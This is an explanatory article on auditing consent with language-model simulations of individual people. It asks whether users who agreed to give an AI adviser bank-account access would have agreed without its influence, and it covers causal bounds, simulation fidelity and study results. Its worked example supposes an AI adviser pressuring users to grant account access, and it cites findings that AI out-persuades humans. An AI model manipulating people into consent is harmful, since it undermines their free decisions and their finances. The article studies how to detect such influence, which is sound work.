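# Using language-model simulations of individuals to check whether a person would have agreed without an AI adviser's influence

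## Simulated people and the question an audit would put to them

A simulated person is a language model given information about one real individual and instructed to answer as that individual would. Researchers in marketing, psychology and political science build such simulations to try out surveys and experiments before, or sometimes instead of, paying real participants. A newer idea is to use them to check consent. When someone agrees to something after talking with a persuasive AI system, an auditor could ask the simulation what that person would have decided without hearing the system's arguments.

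Suppose an AI adviser recommends that its users give it access to their bank accounts until they revoke it, and 70% of them agree. ("The adviser" always means the AI system whose influence is under audit.) The auditor wants to know how many users, and which ones, would have agreed if they had read the same offer in plain wording with no adviser, or heard it from a different adviser. The plain version is the neutral condition. No wording is inherently neutral, so the auditor has to choose a text to treat as neutral and defend that choice. A dependent agreement is one that a user gave with the adviser present but would not have given in the comparison condition.

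The example is invented, but it resembles a real product. In May 2026 OpenAI began letting US subscribers to its Pro plan connect their bank accounts to ChatGPT. According to MacRumors' *ChatGPT Can Now Connect to Your Financial Accounts for Budgeting Advice* (2026), the chatbot can see balances, transactions, investments and liabilities, but it can't see full account numbers or change anything in the accounts. Engadget's *ChatGPT will offer personalized financial advice (if you connect your bank account)* adds that users can disconnect at any time. Neither report describes ChatGPT pressing anyone to connect, as happens in the example.

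Pressure from an AI adviser may substantially change what people agree to. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people. They found that AI systems shifted political attitudes more than champion debaters did and raised charitable donations by over three times as much as professional canvassers did. Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking with an AI system, compared with 24–34% after talking with a human persuader.

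Putting the offer to the same users again in plain words may not show what they would have said without the adviser, because the conversation may already have changed their beliefs. If the adviser convinced one user, Ruth, that the risk of fraud is tiny, she will still believe that when she reads the plain version. Waiting for the effect to wear off helps somewhat. When Hackenburg and colleagues went back to their participants five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect on attitudes had shrunk from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9. But Ruth will have spent those months with an adviser reading her bank statements, and her new answer will reflect how that went. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, raise the same difficulty about patients who lose the capacity to decide and later regain it, since what they report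 afterwards may differ from what they would have said before.

A company that plans ahead can get better evidence from a randomised holdout, in which it shows some randomly chosen users only the plain wording and counts how many agree. If 50% of them agree, compared with 70% of users who have the adviser, the adviser's average effect is 20 percentage points. This is solid evidence, and getting it takes no language model. But Ruth wasn't in the holdout, so the auditor can't determine from this comparison whether her own agreement depended on the adviser. Simulated people are supposed to provide that missing information.

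### How a simulated person is made

The simulations are built from self-reports, meaning what people have said about themselves in surveys or interviews. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had 1,052 US adults talk with an AI voice interviewer for about two hours each. The interviewer followed an existing life-story protocol and asked its own follow-up questions. The transcripts averaged 6,491 words. The same people also completed the General Social Survey (a long-running US survey of attitudes) and a personality inventory, played economic games for real money, and took part in five short experiments.

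Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. The second round measures retest agreement, which is how often people give the same answer when asked again after some weeks. This is the benchmark for predicting their answers, since it would be odd to demand that a model match Ruth's answers more closely than she does herself.

Unlike ordinary survey research, an audit requires the self-reports to be collected before the person talks to the adviser. If Ruth gives her interview afterwards, her answers will already reflect the adviser's influence.

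The builder can then give the model the data in two ways. The simpler is prompting, which puts the transcript or survey answers into the text the model reads before it replies, with an instruction to imitate this person. The other is fine-tuning, which trains the model further and changes its internal weights. Park and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B, a model whose weights anyone can download, on some participants' self-reports paired with their answers to the target questions, then tested it on participants left out of the training. For the bank offer, fine-tuning would require real people's answers to the plain-worded question before the simulation could start, whereas prompting needs only Ruth's file.

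Before putting the question to the model, the builder removes Ruth's own answer from the file, because otherwise the model could copy it. Park and colleagues identify two ways the model can use what remains. It can find the answer in the transcript, given in reply to a different question, or it can infer the answer from something else the participant said. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. By their count, the interviews contained the answer to about one survey item in ten and gave grounds for inferring it for about four more in ten. For roughly half the items, the model had neither. A life-story interview may easily contain nothing about software that reads bank statements, unless Ruth happened to talk about being defrauded.

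A language model works by assigning a probability to each possible next word, given the text so far, so the same simulated person can answer differently on different runs. Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2022), in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, describe two ways of getting an answer out. One is to draw replies at random, many times over, and count them. The other takes the probabilities directly. With a prompt $s$ and permitted answers $c_1, \dots, c_k$, the probability of answer $i$ is

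$$p_i = \frac{p(c_i \mid s)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} p(c_j \mid s)}$$

If the model assigns a probability of 0.54 to "agree", 0.36 to "refuse" and the rest to other text, simulated Ruth agrees with probability 0.54/(0.54 + 0.36), or 0.6. With enough draws, the counting method should give the same figure.

That figure may not describe real human variation. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports a test on a model that, like chatbots, had extra training in following instructions. The model gave the same answer in all 200 calls. When the researchers asked it to describe the whole distribution in a single call, it correctly put 70% on that answer and 30% on the other. So 200 identical refusals from simulated Ruth would be poor evidence that the real Ruth would have refused firmly.

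Then the auditor repeats all this with the adviser's wording, with another adviser's wording, and for the next user. The usual routine is to ask one question at a time and reset the model between prompts. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) calls this "slow" sampling, as opposed to "fast" sampling, in which one elaborate prompt produces a large set of respondents at once. An audit of individuals seems to need slow sampling, because each answer has to rest on one user's file, and the model's answer under the adviser's wording shouldn't influence its answer under plain wording.

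### What goes into the file

Simulated people are built from very different amounts of information. A demographic simulation uses a profile of age, gender, race, political orientation and perhaps income. A persona simulation uses a short written portrait; in the study by Park and colleagues, each participant wrote a paragraph about themselves. A survey-based simulation uses a person's answers to a long list of structured questions, and an interview-based simulation uses the transcript of an interview. Builders can also combine survey answers with an interview transcript.

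A demographic profile is close to useless for identifying *which* users depended on the adviser. Ruth and a neighbour of the same age, sex, race and party get the same simulation, even if one would have refused and the other wouldn't. A profile can also lead the model to assume facts it doesn't state. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, point out that telling a model someone is 65 can evoke retirement, poor health or a certain income, which may not be true of the person. Surveys and interviews supply some of those facts directly. Using them brought the simulations of Park and colleagues closer to the real participants on attitudes and personality, but not in games played for money, which is a problem for an audit about bank accounts.

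A simulation can also look accurate while containing nothing specific to Ruth. If 70% of users agree, a model that answers "agree" for everybody is right 70% of the time. It has captured the item mean, the average human answer to one question, but it lacks individual fidelity, which is how well a simulation predicts a person's deviation from that mean. A milder form of this fault is homogenization, in which the simulated people differ, but their answers vary less than real people's and are more strongly correlated.

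### From silicon samples to digital twins

Researchers first used this method to simulate populations. In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) turned the demographics of each of thousands of US political survey participants into a short first-person backstory and had GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, continue the text. They called the resulting set of simulated respondents a "silicon sample", which stands in for a human survey sample. In one test, GPT-3 listed four words to describe Democrats or Republicans. Human judges thought 61.2% of its lists were written by people, compared with 61.7% of the lists people had written.

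The backstories had a statistical job to do. Write $V$ for a vote and $B$ for a background. The share of people voting a given way is

$$P(V) = \sum_B P(V \mid B)\,P(B)$$

A language model's own mix of backgrounds, $P(B)$, comes from the people who write on the internet. Argyle and colleagues replaced it with the mix in a nationally representative survey and used the model only for $P(V \mid B)$. Their method does not require any single simulated respondent to represent a real person accurately, and they said explicitly that it does not imply that a model can simulate a specific individual. A consent audit does require the model to simulate a specific individual.

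At about the same time, Aher and colleagues simulated experiments. They identified each participant only by a title and surname, such as "Ms. Olson", but each one reacted to an experimental condition, which is closer to what an auditor does. The larger models reproduced known findings on obedience to authority and on whether people accept unfair offers of money. They failed on general knowledge because most participants simulated by the newer models knew the melting point of aluminium exactly. A simulated bank customer who knows precisely how account-linking services store credentials would cause the same kind of problem in an audit.

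Park and colleagues took the step to simulating named, real individuals in 2024, in the first version of their interview study. According to *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025), the main result was that the simulations reproduced people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own two weeks later. The 85% is the simulations' accuracy divided by people's consistency with their own earlier answers, so it is not the percentage of answers the simulations got right.

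Partly because the raw interviews are not public, Toubia and colleagues built a public data set. Over four waves in early 2025, 2,058 Americans answered more than 500 questions on personality, reasoning, money and purchases. The final wave repeated the experiments on judgement and choice to measure how consistently participants answered. Where an experiment had several versions and each participant saw only one, they got the same version both times. This kept differences in wording from affecting the retest, but it also means that no participant answered those problems in more than one version. The data can therefore be used to test whether a simulation correctly predicts how a group reacts to new wording, but not how an individual such as Ruth would.

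Toubia and colleagues call their simulations "digital twins", as does much of the recent literature, and list about ten firms, including the pollster Ipsos, that sell services based on silicon samples. *Concordance Plausibility Check for Intervention-Conditioned Human Digital Twins* (2026) follows the US National Academies in defining a digital twin as a virtual representation that is continually updated with data from its physical counterpart. A simulation built from one interview is a snapshot, so "simulated person" is the safer name.

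### A proposal put together from these parts

No company or regulator is known to have audited consent in this way. The method is a proposal, and its parts come from research done for other purposes.

*The Digital Twin Counterfactual Framework* (Laudy, 2026) is the nearest general statement of this idea. Laudy proposes simulating each person with and without a treatment, then comparing the simulation with reality in the one condition the person experienced. In the bank example, simulated Ruth should agree after reading the adviser's pitch, because the real Ruth did. If the simulations pass that check across many users, their answers under plain wording become somewhat more credible. How much more depends on an assumption Laudy states openly, that a model accurate in the observed condition is about as accurate in the other. The paper contains no empirical test, and Laudy treats language models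 as only one possible way to run the simulations.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, come closest in subject. They asked 205 people which personal data they would let an AI agent use in various situations. They then predicted each user's next decision by combining a language model that had seen some of the user's earlier decisions with a method that draws on the choices of users who had decided similarly. The prediction was meant to decide on the user's behalf and spare her interruptions. An audit, by contrast, needs a prediction about a condition the user never faced.

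Medicine has the most developed argument for acting on such predictions. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024) proposed a model that would infer what an incapacitated patient would choose. Earp and colleagues now defend the idea against its critics, though their own prototype is still unfinished and untested. Ruth's case differs because she has already said yes, while an incapacitated patient can't give an answer that competes with the prediction.

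Building the simulation also raises a consent problem. *Cognitive Digital Twins* (2026) uses the name "shadow twin" for a model of someone's mind that others build without that person's knowledge or meaningful consent, and lists testing persuasion strategies among its likely uses. A company that holds simulations of its users for an audit could also use them to test the adviser's pitch. An honest auditor therefore has to ask users first, and some will decline. People who turn down a two-hour interview about their lives are unlikely to be a random sample of customers, and may well include those who were most reluctant to share their bank data.

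## What it means that a person would have decided otherwise

$Y(1)$ is Ruth's decision after talking with the adviser, and $Y(0)$ is the decision she would have made in the comparison condition. Each equals 1 if she agrees and 0 if she refuses. Statisticians call these two numbers potential outcomes. Ruth's agreement is dependent if $Y(1)=1$ and $Y(0)=0$. The auditor can observe only $Y(1)$ for Ruth, and only $Y(0)$ for a user in the holdout. In 1986 the statistician Paul Holland called this the fundamental problem of causal inference. A bigger sample doesn't solve it, because the auditor still sees only one of the two decisions for each added user.

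$Y(0)$ is undefined until the auditor chooses the comparison. Ruth's agreement might depend on the adviser if the alternative is plain text, but not if it is a rival adviser who would also have persuaded her. The notation also assumes that the adviser is the same for everyone and that one user's adviser doesn't affect another user's decision. If Ruth's neighbour took the adviser's advice and then recommended the service to her, her answer to the plain text would depend on what the neighbour's adviser had said. Laudy lists both assumptions as untestable.

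$Y(0)$ may not always have a definite value. People sometimes change their answers on a retest two weeks later, so some users could probably have decided either way after reading the plain text. An auditor can sensibly ask how likely these users were to refuse, but "she would have refused" is too strong a claim.

### The average effect and the number of people persuaded

The average effect is the mean of $Y(1)-Y(0)$ over all users, which is 20 percentage points in the bank example. The effect among people of a given kind is the same mean taken over, say, retired users or users who have been defrauded before. A holdout measures both, if it contains enough people of that kind. Dependent agreement is a different quantity:

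$$P\big(Y(0)=0 \mid Y(1)=1\big)$$

Some agreements would not have happened without the adviser's influence. The computer scientist Judea Pearl calls the share of agreements for which this is true the probability of necessity. *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) shows how precisely data can determine it.

The average effect can be close to zero even when an AI system changes a lot of decisions. Lehner and Yeo (2025), in *When is using AI the rational choice?*, use invented figures from radiology to compare the diagnosis a clinician makes using AI with the one she would have made alone. Clinicians report cancer in 32% of cases with the AI and 32.5% without it. But the AI changes the diagnosis in 19.5% of cases, from negative to positive in 9.5% and from positive to negative in 10%, so the changes nearly cancel out.

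Lehner and Yeo also explain why asking the decision-maker isn't a good way to find out. They expect clinicians to overestimate their unaided judgement and, once they know about an error, to believe wrongly that they would have avoided it. Ruth could easily make the same mistake if her account were emptied and someone then asked her whether she would have signed up without the adviser.

Economists who study persuasion have also arrived at Pearl's probability of necessity. *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-In-Differences* (Jun and Lee, 2024) distinguishes two persuasion rates. The forward rate is the share persuaded by a message among people who would have refused without it. The backward rate, which is the probability of necessity, is the share who would have refused without the message among people who heard it and agreed.

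Suppose for now that the bank adviser never causes a user who would have agreed to refuse. It persuades 20 of every 50 users who would have refused, a forward rate of 40%, and 20 of every 70 agreements depend on it, a backward rate of 28.6%. The forward rate measures how persuasive the pitch is. An auditor who doubts agreements that users have already given needs the backward rate. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 48% of initial opponents supported a policy after talking with an AI system. That figure is closer to a forward rate, so it can't be read as the share of agreements that depended on the AI.

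### What a holdout can establish

Unless we assume that the adviser dissuades nobody from agreeing, the holdout gives only a range for how many people would have decided otherwise. The table shows two populations that would both produce 70% agreement when the adviser is present and 50% in the neutral condition.

| What the user would do | Fewest dependent agreements | Most dependent agreements |
|---|---|---|
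| Agree in both conditions | 50% | 20% |
| Agree only with the adviser | 20% | 50% |
| Agree only to the plain wording | 0% | 30% |
| Refuse in both conditions | 30% | 0% |

The lower bound comes from subtracting the 50% of users who agree without the adviser from the 70% who agree with the adviser present. Users who agree in both conditions cancel out, so the difference of 20 percentage points is the share of users the adviser persuades minus the share it dissuades. The share it dissuades can't be negative, so the adviser persuades at least 20% of all users, which is 0.20/0.70, or 28.6%, of those who agree when it is present.

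For the upper bound, every persuaded user is someone who would have refused the plain wording. Only 50% of users refuse it, so at most 0.50/0.70, or 71.4%, of the agreements are dependent. With $p_1$ for the share agreeing with the adviser and $p_0$ for the share agreeing in the neutral condition, the general rule is

$$\frac{\max(0,\;p_1-p_0)}{p_1}\;\le\;P\big(Y(0)=0\mid Y(1)=1\big)\;\le\;\frac{\min(p_1,\;1-p_0)}{p_1}$$

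Tian and Pearl proved that nobody can narrow this range without more assumptions or more kinds of data. A holdout of ten million users would still leave it at 28.6% to 71.4%.

If the adviser puts nobody off, the assumption mentioned above, then the lower bound is the exact answer. Tian and Pearl call this assumption monotonicity, and Jun and Lee call it "no backlash". It may not hold, because pushy sales talk can backfire, and an adviser that answers questions frankly might mention a risk that the plain text leaves out.

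A holdout can refute the assumption by showing that some group of users agrees less often when the adviser is present than when it is absent. If no group does, the assumption could still be false, because the users the adviser persuades may offset those it puts off within every group.

Courts face a similar problem when they decide whether an exposure caused someone's illness. According to Tian and Pearl, courts have often required that the exposure at least double the risk, because the probability of necessity must exceed one half when the risk more than doubles. In the bank example, the ratio is only 0.70/0.50, or 1.4. Agreement in the neutral condition would have to be below 35% for the holdout alone to show that most agreements were dependent.

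Knowing more about the users narrows the range. Suppose they fall into two equal groups. In the trusting group, 90% agree when the adviser is involved and 80% agree when given only the plain wording. In the wary group, the figures are 50% and 20%. The overall rates are still 70% and 50%, but the adviser can't have persuaded more than 20% of the trusting group, because only 20% of them refuse the plain wording, or more than 50% of the wary group, because only 50% of them agree when it is involved. That averages to at most 35% of all users, which is half of the 70% who agree when the adviser is involved, so the upper bound drops from 71.4% to 50%.

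The lower bound stays at 28.6% because the adviser raised agreement by 10 points in one group and 30 in the other, which still averages 20. It would rise only if the adviser had lowered agreement in one of the groups. Kuroki (2012), in *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"*, showed how measuring people's characteristics narrows the bounds in general, and *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) does something similar with partial knowledge of what causes what.

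Splitting users into trusting and wary matters more for individuals than for the total. Between 11% and 22% of trusting users' agreements were dependent, compared with at least 60%, and possibly all, of wary users' agreements. If Ruth is wary, the auditor has a reason to re-examine her agreement.

Better prediction can bring the two bounds closer together. If a user's file predicted her answer to the plain wording with certainty, the bounds would meet and the auditor would know whether her agreement was dependent. Far less accurate simulations could still help. An auditor could group users by their simulations' answers, then use the holdout to measure the real agreement rates in each group. Because these bounds are computed from real decisions, poor simulations would fail to narrow the range but wouldn't make it wrong.

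All of these figures assume that the adviser is assigned at random. In an ordinary product launch, users choose whether to open it, and those who do may already have been more inclined to agree. Tian and Pearl show that combining records of such choices with an experiment can still bound the share of agreements that depended on the adviser. Suppose half the customers open the adviser and 80% of them agree, while the other half read the plain page and 40% of them agree. In a separate holdout, drawn from all customers and shown only the plain page, 50% agree. Customers who would have chosen the plain page anyway account for 20 of those 50 percentage points, so those who would have opened the adviser account for the other 30. Since they are half of all customers, 60% of them would have agreed without the adviser, and between 25% and 50% of the agreements among adviser users were dependent.

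### Which of a simulation's answers data can check

For a user with file $x$, a simulation estimates the probability of agreeing with the adviser, $\hat p_1(x)$, and the probability of agreeing to the plain wording, $\hat p_0(x)$. An auditor with a holdout can check both estimates by comparing predicted and actual agreement rates in each condition among real users with similar files. A simulation that passes has marginal validity, meaning that its estimates are accurate for each condition separately.

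Dependent agreement also requires joint validity, meaning that the simulation correctly links one person's two answers. The relevant number is

$$\hat P\big(Y(1)=1,\;Y(0)=0 \mid x\big)$$

and no data set contains the pairs of real answers needed to check it. Laudy proves that two simulators can match reality equally well in each condition, pass all the same tests against observed decisions, and still disagree about individuals. The two columns of the table above could be the output of two such simulators, one of which finds that 28.6% of agreements were dependent and the other 71.4%.

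Laudy gives the example of a medical treatment that raises the average score from 5 to 6. If each patient's scores with and without the treatment have a strong positive correlation, the treatment helps 87% of patients. If the correlation is moderately negative, it helps 61% and harms 39%. The distribution of scores with the treatment is the same in both cases, and so is the distribution without it.

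An auditor may choose the link between a person's two answers without realising it. Suppose the model gives every user a 0.7 chance of agreeing with the adviser and a 0.5 chance of agreeing to the plain wording, and the auditor asks the two questions in separate calls. The answers will be independent, so half of the simulated users who agree with the adviser will refuse the plain wording, and the audit will report that 50% of agreements were dependent. If the files then improve enough to separate trusting users from wary ones, the same audit will report 41%. Both figures lie within the bounds, but both assume that a person's two answers are independent given her file, and nobody has measured whether they are.

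Laudy describes several ways to keep the two answers from being independent. The auditor can request both in one prompt, fix the model's random seed, have the model write a hidden profile of the person and derive both answers from it, or impose a correlation afterwards. Each method assumes a link between the answers without providing evidence that the link is right. Laudy therefore recommends reporting the bounds first and then showing how the estimate changes with the assumed link. Crossover data, from people who go through both conditions at different times, come closest to a direct check. An auditor could ask users to decide on the plain text first and introduce the adviser later, although having refused once may affect how they respond to the pitch.

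### From one condition to the other

An audit without a holdout has no real answers to the plain wording, so it depends entirely on Laudy's assumption that the simulation's accuracy in the observed condition carries over to the unobserved one.

If an audit includes only users who agreed, two models can predict every decision correctly and still give opposite results. With a model that always answers "agree", the audit counts no agreements as dependent. With a model that agrees when shown the adviser's pitch and refuses otherwise, it counts all of them as dependent.

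Laudy includes this gap in the error bound. If the simulation's error in the observed condition is at most $\varepsilon$, its error in the other condition is at most $\varepsilon+\delta$, where $\delta$ is a penalty for extrapolating. The auditor can measure $\varepsilon$ but has to argue that $\delta$ is small. The argument is easier when the two conditions are alike, as with two doses of one drug, and when the simulator treats both the same way. A long conversation about a bank offer contains arguments, reassurance and perhaps flattery that a plain paragraph about the same offer does not, so a model could handle one well and the other badly.

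A placebo test gives some warning of error, because two plain wordings that produce the same agreement rate among real users should also do so among simulated ones. A holdout is much better, because it lets the auditor measure the error under plain wording directly and compare the simulated average effect with the real one. But a holdout doesn't reveal how Ruth's two answers are linked, so an auditor can solve the problem of moving between conditions without establishing joint validity.

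### Observing the same subject twice

Anesti, Hill and Joseph (2025), in *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models*, suggest that simulation avoids the fundamental problem of causal inference. Because the subjects are simulated, they write, "we are always able to observe the same subject under any treatment state". They had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023, answer the Bank of England's survey of inflation attitudes as real respondents, using prompts that described each respondent's age, income, region and similar facts. Some prompts also gave recent price rises. They took the difference between a respondent's simulated answers with and without that information as the individual treatment effect.

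The claim is true of the simulated subjects, because the model can answer both prompts for the same profile any number of times. But it doesn't follow that the real respondent would have answered either prompt that way, and in this study the match was very poor. In the sample used to tune the model, the correlation between simulated and real answers was between 0.03 and 0.05, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. In the main sample, at the setting that best reproduced the overall distribution, the simulated average for current inflation was within a percentage point of the human average, but the correlation across individuals was −0.01.

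Anesti and colleagues acknowledge that the model isn't necessarily a good guide to individuals, and they point out that shuffling the answer options separately for each respondent may have lowered the correlations. Newer models with more detailed files on each respondent should do better. The effects are harder to defend. Adding the price information raised the average simulated answer by 6.7 percentage points, but the survey contains no comparable people who hadn't experienced the price rises. Each effect is the difference between a simulated answer with the price information and one without it, so even perfect agreement with the survey would have validated only the answer with it.

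### Taking the real agreement into account

Pearl's method for working out what would have happened is to infer the person's hidden state from what she actually did, change the condition while keeping that state fixed, and then predict what she would have done.

*Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2020) works through these steps with small game-playing programs. A program entered one of two rooms, depending on which gate was open, and picked up either a red or a green pill. The researchers had trained one program to prefer red and another to prefer green. They watched one of the two, without knowing which, take a red pill, and asked what it would have done had the other gate been open. Before they saw the choice, red and green were equally likely. After seeing it, they put the probability that this was the red-preferring program at 0.996,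 and the probability that it would have taken the red pill in the other room too at 0.992.

For Ruth, the hidden state might be how much she trusts companies with her data. Suppose her file doesn't reveal whether she belongs to the trusting group or the wary one. Before she decides, the chance that she would refuse the plain wording is 50%, the average of 20% and 80%. Then she agrees with the adviser. Trusting users agree more often, so her agreement raises the chance that she is one of them from 50% to 0.45/0.70, or 64%. If nothing else links her two answers, the chance that she would have refused the plain wording is now

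$$0.643\times 0.20+0.357\times 0.80=0.414$$

An auditor who gives the simulation Ruth's file and asks only the plain-worded question gets 50%. That is the correct average for people with files like hers, but Ruth is one of those who agreed. If people who are more likely to agree in one condition are also more likely to agree in the other, leaving out the fact that a person actually agreed makes dependent agreement look more common than it is.

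A weakness of Laudy's definition of a simulated counterfactual is that it draws the simulation's random element afresh for each person instead of inferring it from what the person did. But adding "Ruth agreed when the adviser asked" to the prompt may lead the model to repeat that answer just to be consistent with the prompt. A more careful auditor could have the model write many versions of Ruth that fit her file, give each one the adviser's pitch, and then give the plain wording only to those who agreed. The result would still depend on how widely the model varied the versions.

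Déletang and colleagues stress that the first step needs a reference population. They could identify the program because they knew which kinds of program existed and how each behaved. Without comparable knowledge about bank customers, we can learn little about Ruth from her agreement. Déletang and colleagues also accept that such counterfactual claims can't be verified empirically.

### Why a fixed random draw doesn't hold Ruth fixed

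One technical method appears to perform all three steps for a language model. In *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) save the random numbers that selected the words of one answer and reuse them after changing part of the text. Their software adds a random number to the logarithm of each word's probability and picks the word with the highest total. When the random numbers from an earlier run aren't available, *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) offers a way to infer suitable ones from the text the model produced.

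Applying this method to the bank offer, with a single choice between "agree" and "refuse", assumes that the adviser puts nobody off. Any draw that produces "agree" at a probability of 0.5, under the plain wording, also produces it at 0.7, with the adviser, so no simulated user agrees to the plain wording and then refuses the adviser. The share of dependent agreements is therefore 0.20/0.70, or 28.6%, which is exactly the lower bound. Separate draws from the same model, with the same probabilities, gave 50%. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) notes that reusing the noise always makes the word the model originally chose more likely in the new condition.

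Chatzi and colleagues point out that different methods of sampling words can match the model's probabilities exactly and still give different counterfactuals. They chose their method partly because it keeps the new text close to the old, and they warn that the results may not fit the way people understand cause and effect. In one of their examples, a model wrote a story in which Captain Lyra loses everything she loves. When they renamed the captain Maeve and kept the same random numbers, the story ended with her reunited with a lost love.

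Ruth's decision may have varied with her mood, how carefully she read, or whether she had just seen a news story about fraud. Her file contains none of this information, and the random numbers generated by the software don't supply it. If the model's draw produced "agree" under the adviser's pitch, that doesn't show why Ruth agreed. Reusing the draw under the plain wording gives a repeatable answer about the model, but still leaves out Ruth's own reasons for wavering.

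## How closely simulated individuals match the people they represent

To audit Ruth's agreement, the auditor needs a simulation that captures how she differs from other users, which high average accuracy doesn't guarantee.

In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) describe three levels of match between simulations and people. Simulations have item-mean fidelity if their average answer to a question equals the human average. They have distributional fidelity if their answers also spread around that average as human answers do. Individual fidelity, the most demanding level, requires each simulation's answers to match those of the person it represents. Shuffling the simulated answers among the users would keep the average and the spread the same but remove individual fidelity.

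Suppose five users rate, from 1 to 7, how comfortable they would be letting software read their bank statements. The table shows made-up answers and three ways of predicting them.

| | Real answer | Same answer for everyone | Right answers, wrong people | Right order, too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Omar | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Lena | 4 | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| Joe | 5 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
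| Priya | 6 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| Accuracy | | 80% | 73% | 70% |
| Correlation with real answers | | none | 0 | 0.94 |

Accuracy here is 100% minus the average error, with that error expressed as a percentage of the largest possible error, 6 points. Predicting 4 for everyone gives the highest accuracy but doesn't distinguish between users. The predictions in the last column have the lowest accuracy but rank the users almost perfectly, so they would be more useful to an auditor looking for the most reluctant users.

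Ahn and colleagues reviewed 52 empirical papers that used simulated respondents. Only six compared the predictions with each participant's answers across several questions. None of the six reported how accurate it would have been to predict the average answer to each question for every participant.

### Interviews, surveys and 150 questions

The most encouraging results come from Park and colleagues. In the current version of their study, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 simulated each of the 1,052 adults they had interviewed and answered 150 questions from the General Social Survey as that person. They had already checked all 54,694 pairings of survey and interview questions and dropped 27 survey questions that were near-duplicates of interview questions. The table shows how often each method gave the participant's exact answer.

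| Basis of the prediction | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The sample's most common answer | 59.3% |
| A paragraph the participant wrote | 59.7% |
| Demographics | 60.4% |
| Survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey | 72.8% |
| Interview and survey, with a fine-tuned Qwen model | 75.2% |
| The participant's own answer two weeks later | 79.5% |

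Using demographics improved accuracy by about one percentage point over always choosing the most common answer. With both the interview and the survey answers, the simulations closed two-thirds of the gap between the accuracy of that guess and the participants' own consistency. This improvement reflects information about individuals, since the most common answer is the same for everyone.

The fine-tuned model had the advantage of training on other participants' answers to the target questions. A conventional statistical method with the same advantage scored 72.6% using demographics and the rest of each person's survey answers. Claude matched that score without seeing anyone's answers to the target questions. Training on those answers wasn't enough by itself, since the Qwen model scored only 62.2% when Park and colleagues fine-tuned it on demographics instead of interviews and surveys.

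An auditor might not need a full two-hour interview with Ruth. When Park and colleagues deleted a random 80% of each transcript, the accuracy of interview-based simulations fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Replacing the full transcripts with bullet-point summaries lowered it to 68.7%, so most of the useful information was in the facts people reported rather than how they spoke. Interviews worked better than surveys for questions about work, religion and well-being, but worse for attitudes.

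On personality, the correlation between simulated and real trait scores rose from 0.73 with demographics to 0.86 with interviews and surveys, compared with 0.95 on the retest. The 0.73 is weak evidence that the demographic simulations captured individual differences, because their average error was 0.65 on a five-point scale, the same as giving everyone the sample's average scores. Most people score higher on agreeableness than on neuroticism, and a simulation that reflects this can correlate well with a person's five scores without containing much about that person. Interviews and surveys reduced the error to 0.47, compared with 0.30 on the retest.

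In the economic games, the extra information from interviews and surveys didn't help. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.29 with interviews and surveys, 0.27 with demographics, and 0.28 when predicting the average choice for everyone. Yet people's own choices were fairly consistent, with a correlation of 0.90 between the two rounds and an average difference of 0.21, so there were stable differences between people to predict. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may capture the values people say they hold without capturing how they act on those values when money is at stake.

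Three of the researchers, Joon Sung Park, Percy Liang and Michael Bernstein, cofounded Simile, a company that develops simulations of human behaviour. Two others have financial interests in this kind of business. The researchers report that they designed the study and collected the data before founding the companies, but made the revisions afterwards.

### What the retest figure and the "85%" mean

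The retest figure is a benchmark, but it isn't a ceiling on accuracy. Suppose Ruth would say yes to some question nine times out of ten, depending on her mood. Two of her answers will match with probability

$$0.9^2+0.1^2=0.82$$

If a person answers "yes" to a question 90% of the time, a model that always predicts "yes" for her will be right 90% of the time. A good simulation could therefore predict people better than their own earlier answers do, because a single earlier answer contains noise too.

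The 85% in the 2024 version of the study is the simulations' accuracy divided by the participants' retest agreement. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) gives the corresponding figures from an intermediate version of the study as 83% for simulations based on interviews, 86% for interviews plus surveys, and 74% for demographics.

This scale makes weak predictions look strong. Dividing the current averages in the same way gives 92% for interviews plus surveys and 75% for always choosing the most common answer. If that baseline was about the same in 2024, a score of 85% meant that the simulations had closed about two-fifths of the gap between the baseline and the participants' own consistency.

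The same thing happened with the public data set of Toubia and colleagues, whose simulations seemed to do well when measured against the retest. In Ahn and colleagues' reconstruction of that evaluation, the simulations reached 89.0% of retest accuracy, while predicting the item mean for everyone reached 92.6%.

### Nineteen studies with new questions

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports 19 new studies of people in that data set, on subjects such as privacy, hiring algorithms, misinformation and luxury goods. The researchers, who came from different areas of social science, preregistered 164 outcomes and reused experimental set-ups from published research in some of the studies. In total, 1,784 people took part, many of them in several studies. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, then answered the same questions for each person after reading that person's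 answers to more than 500 earlier questions. *Science Advances* published the paper in 2026.

| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
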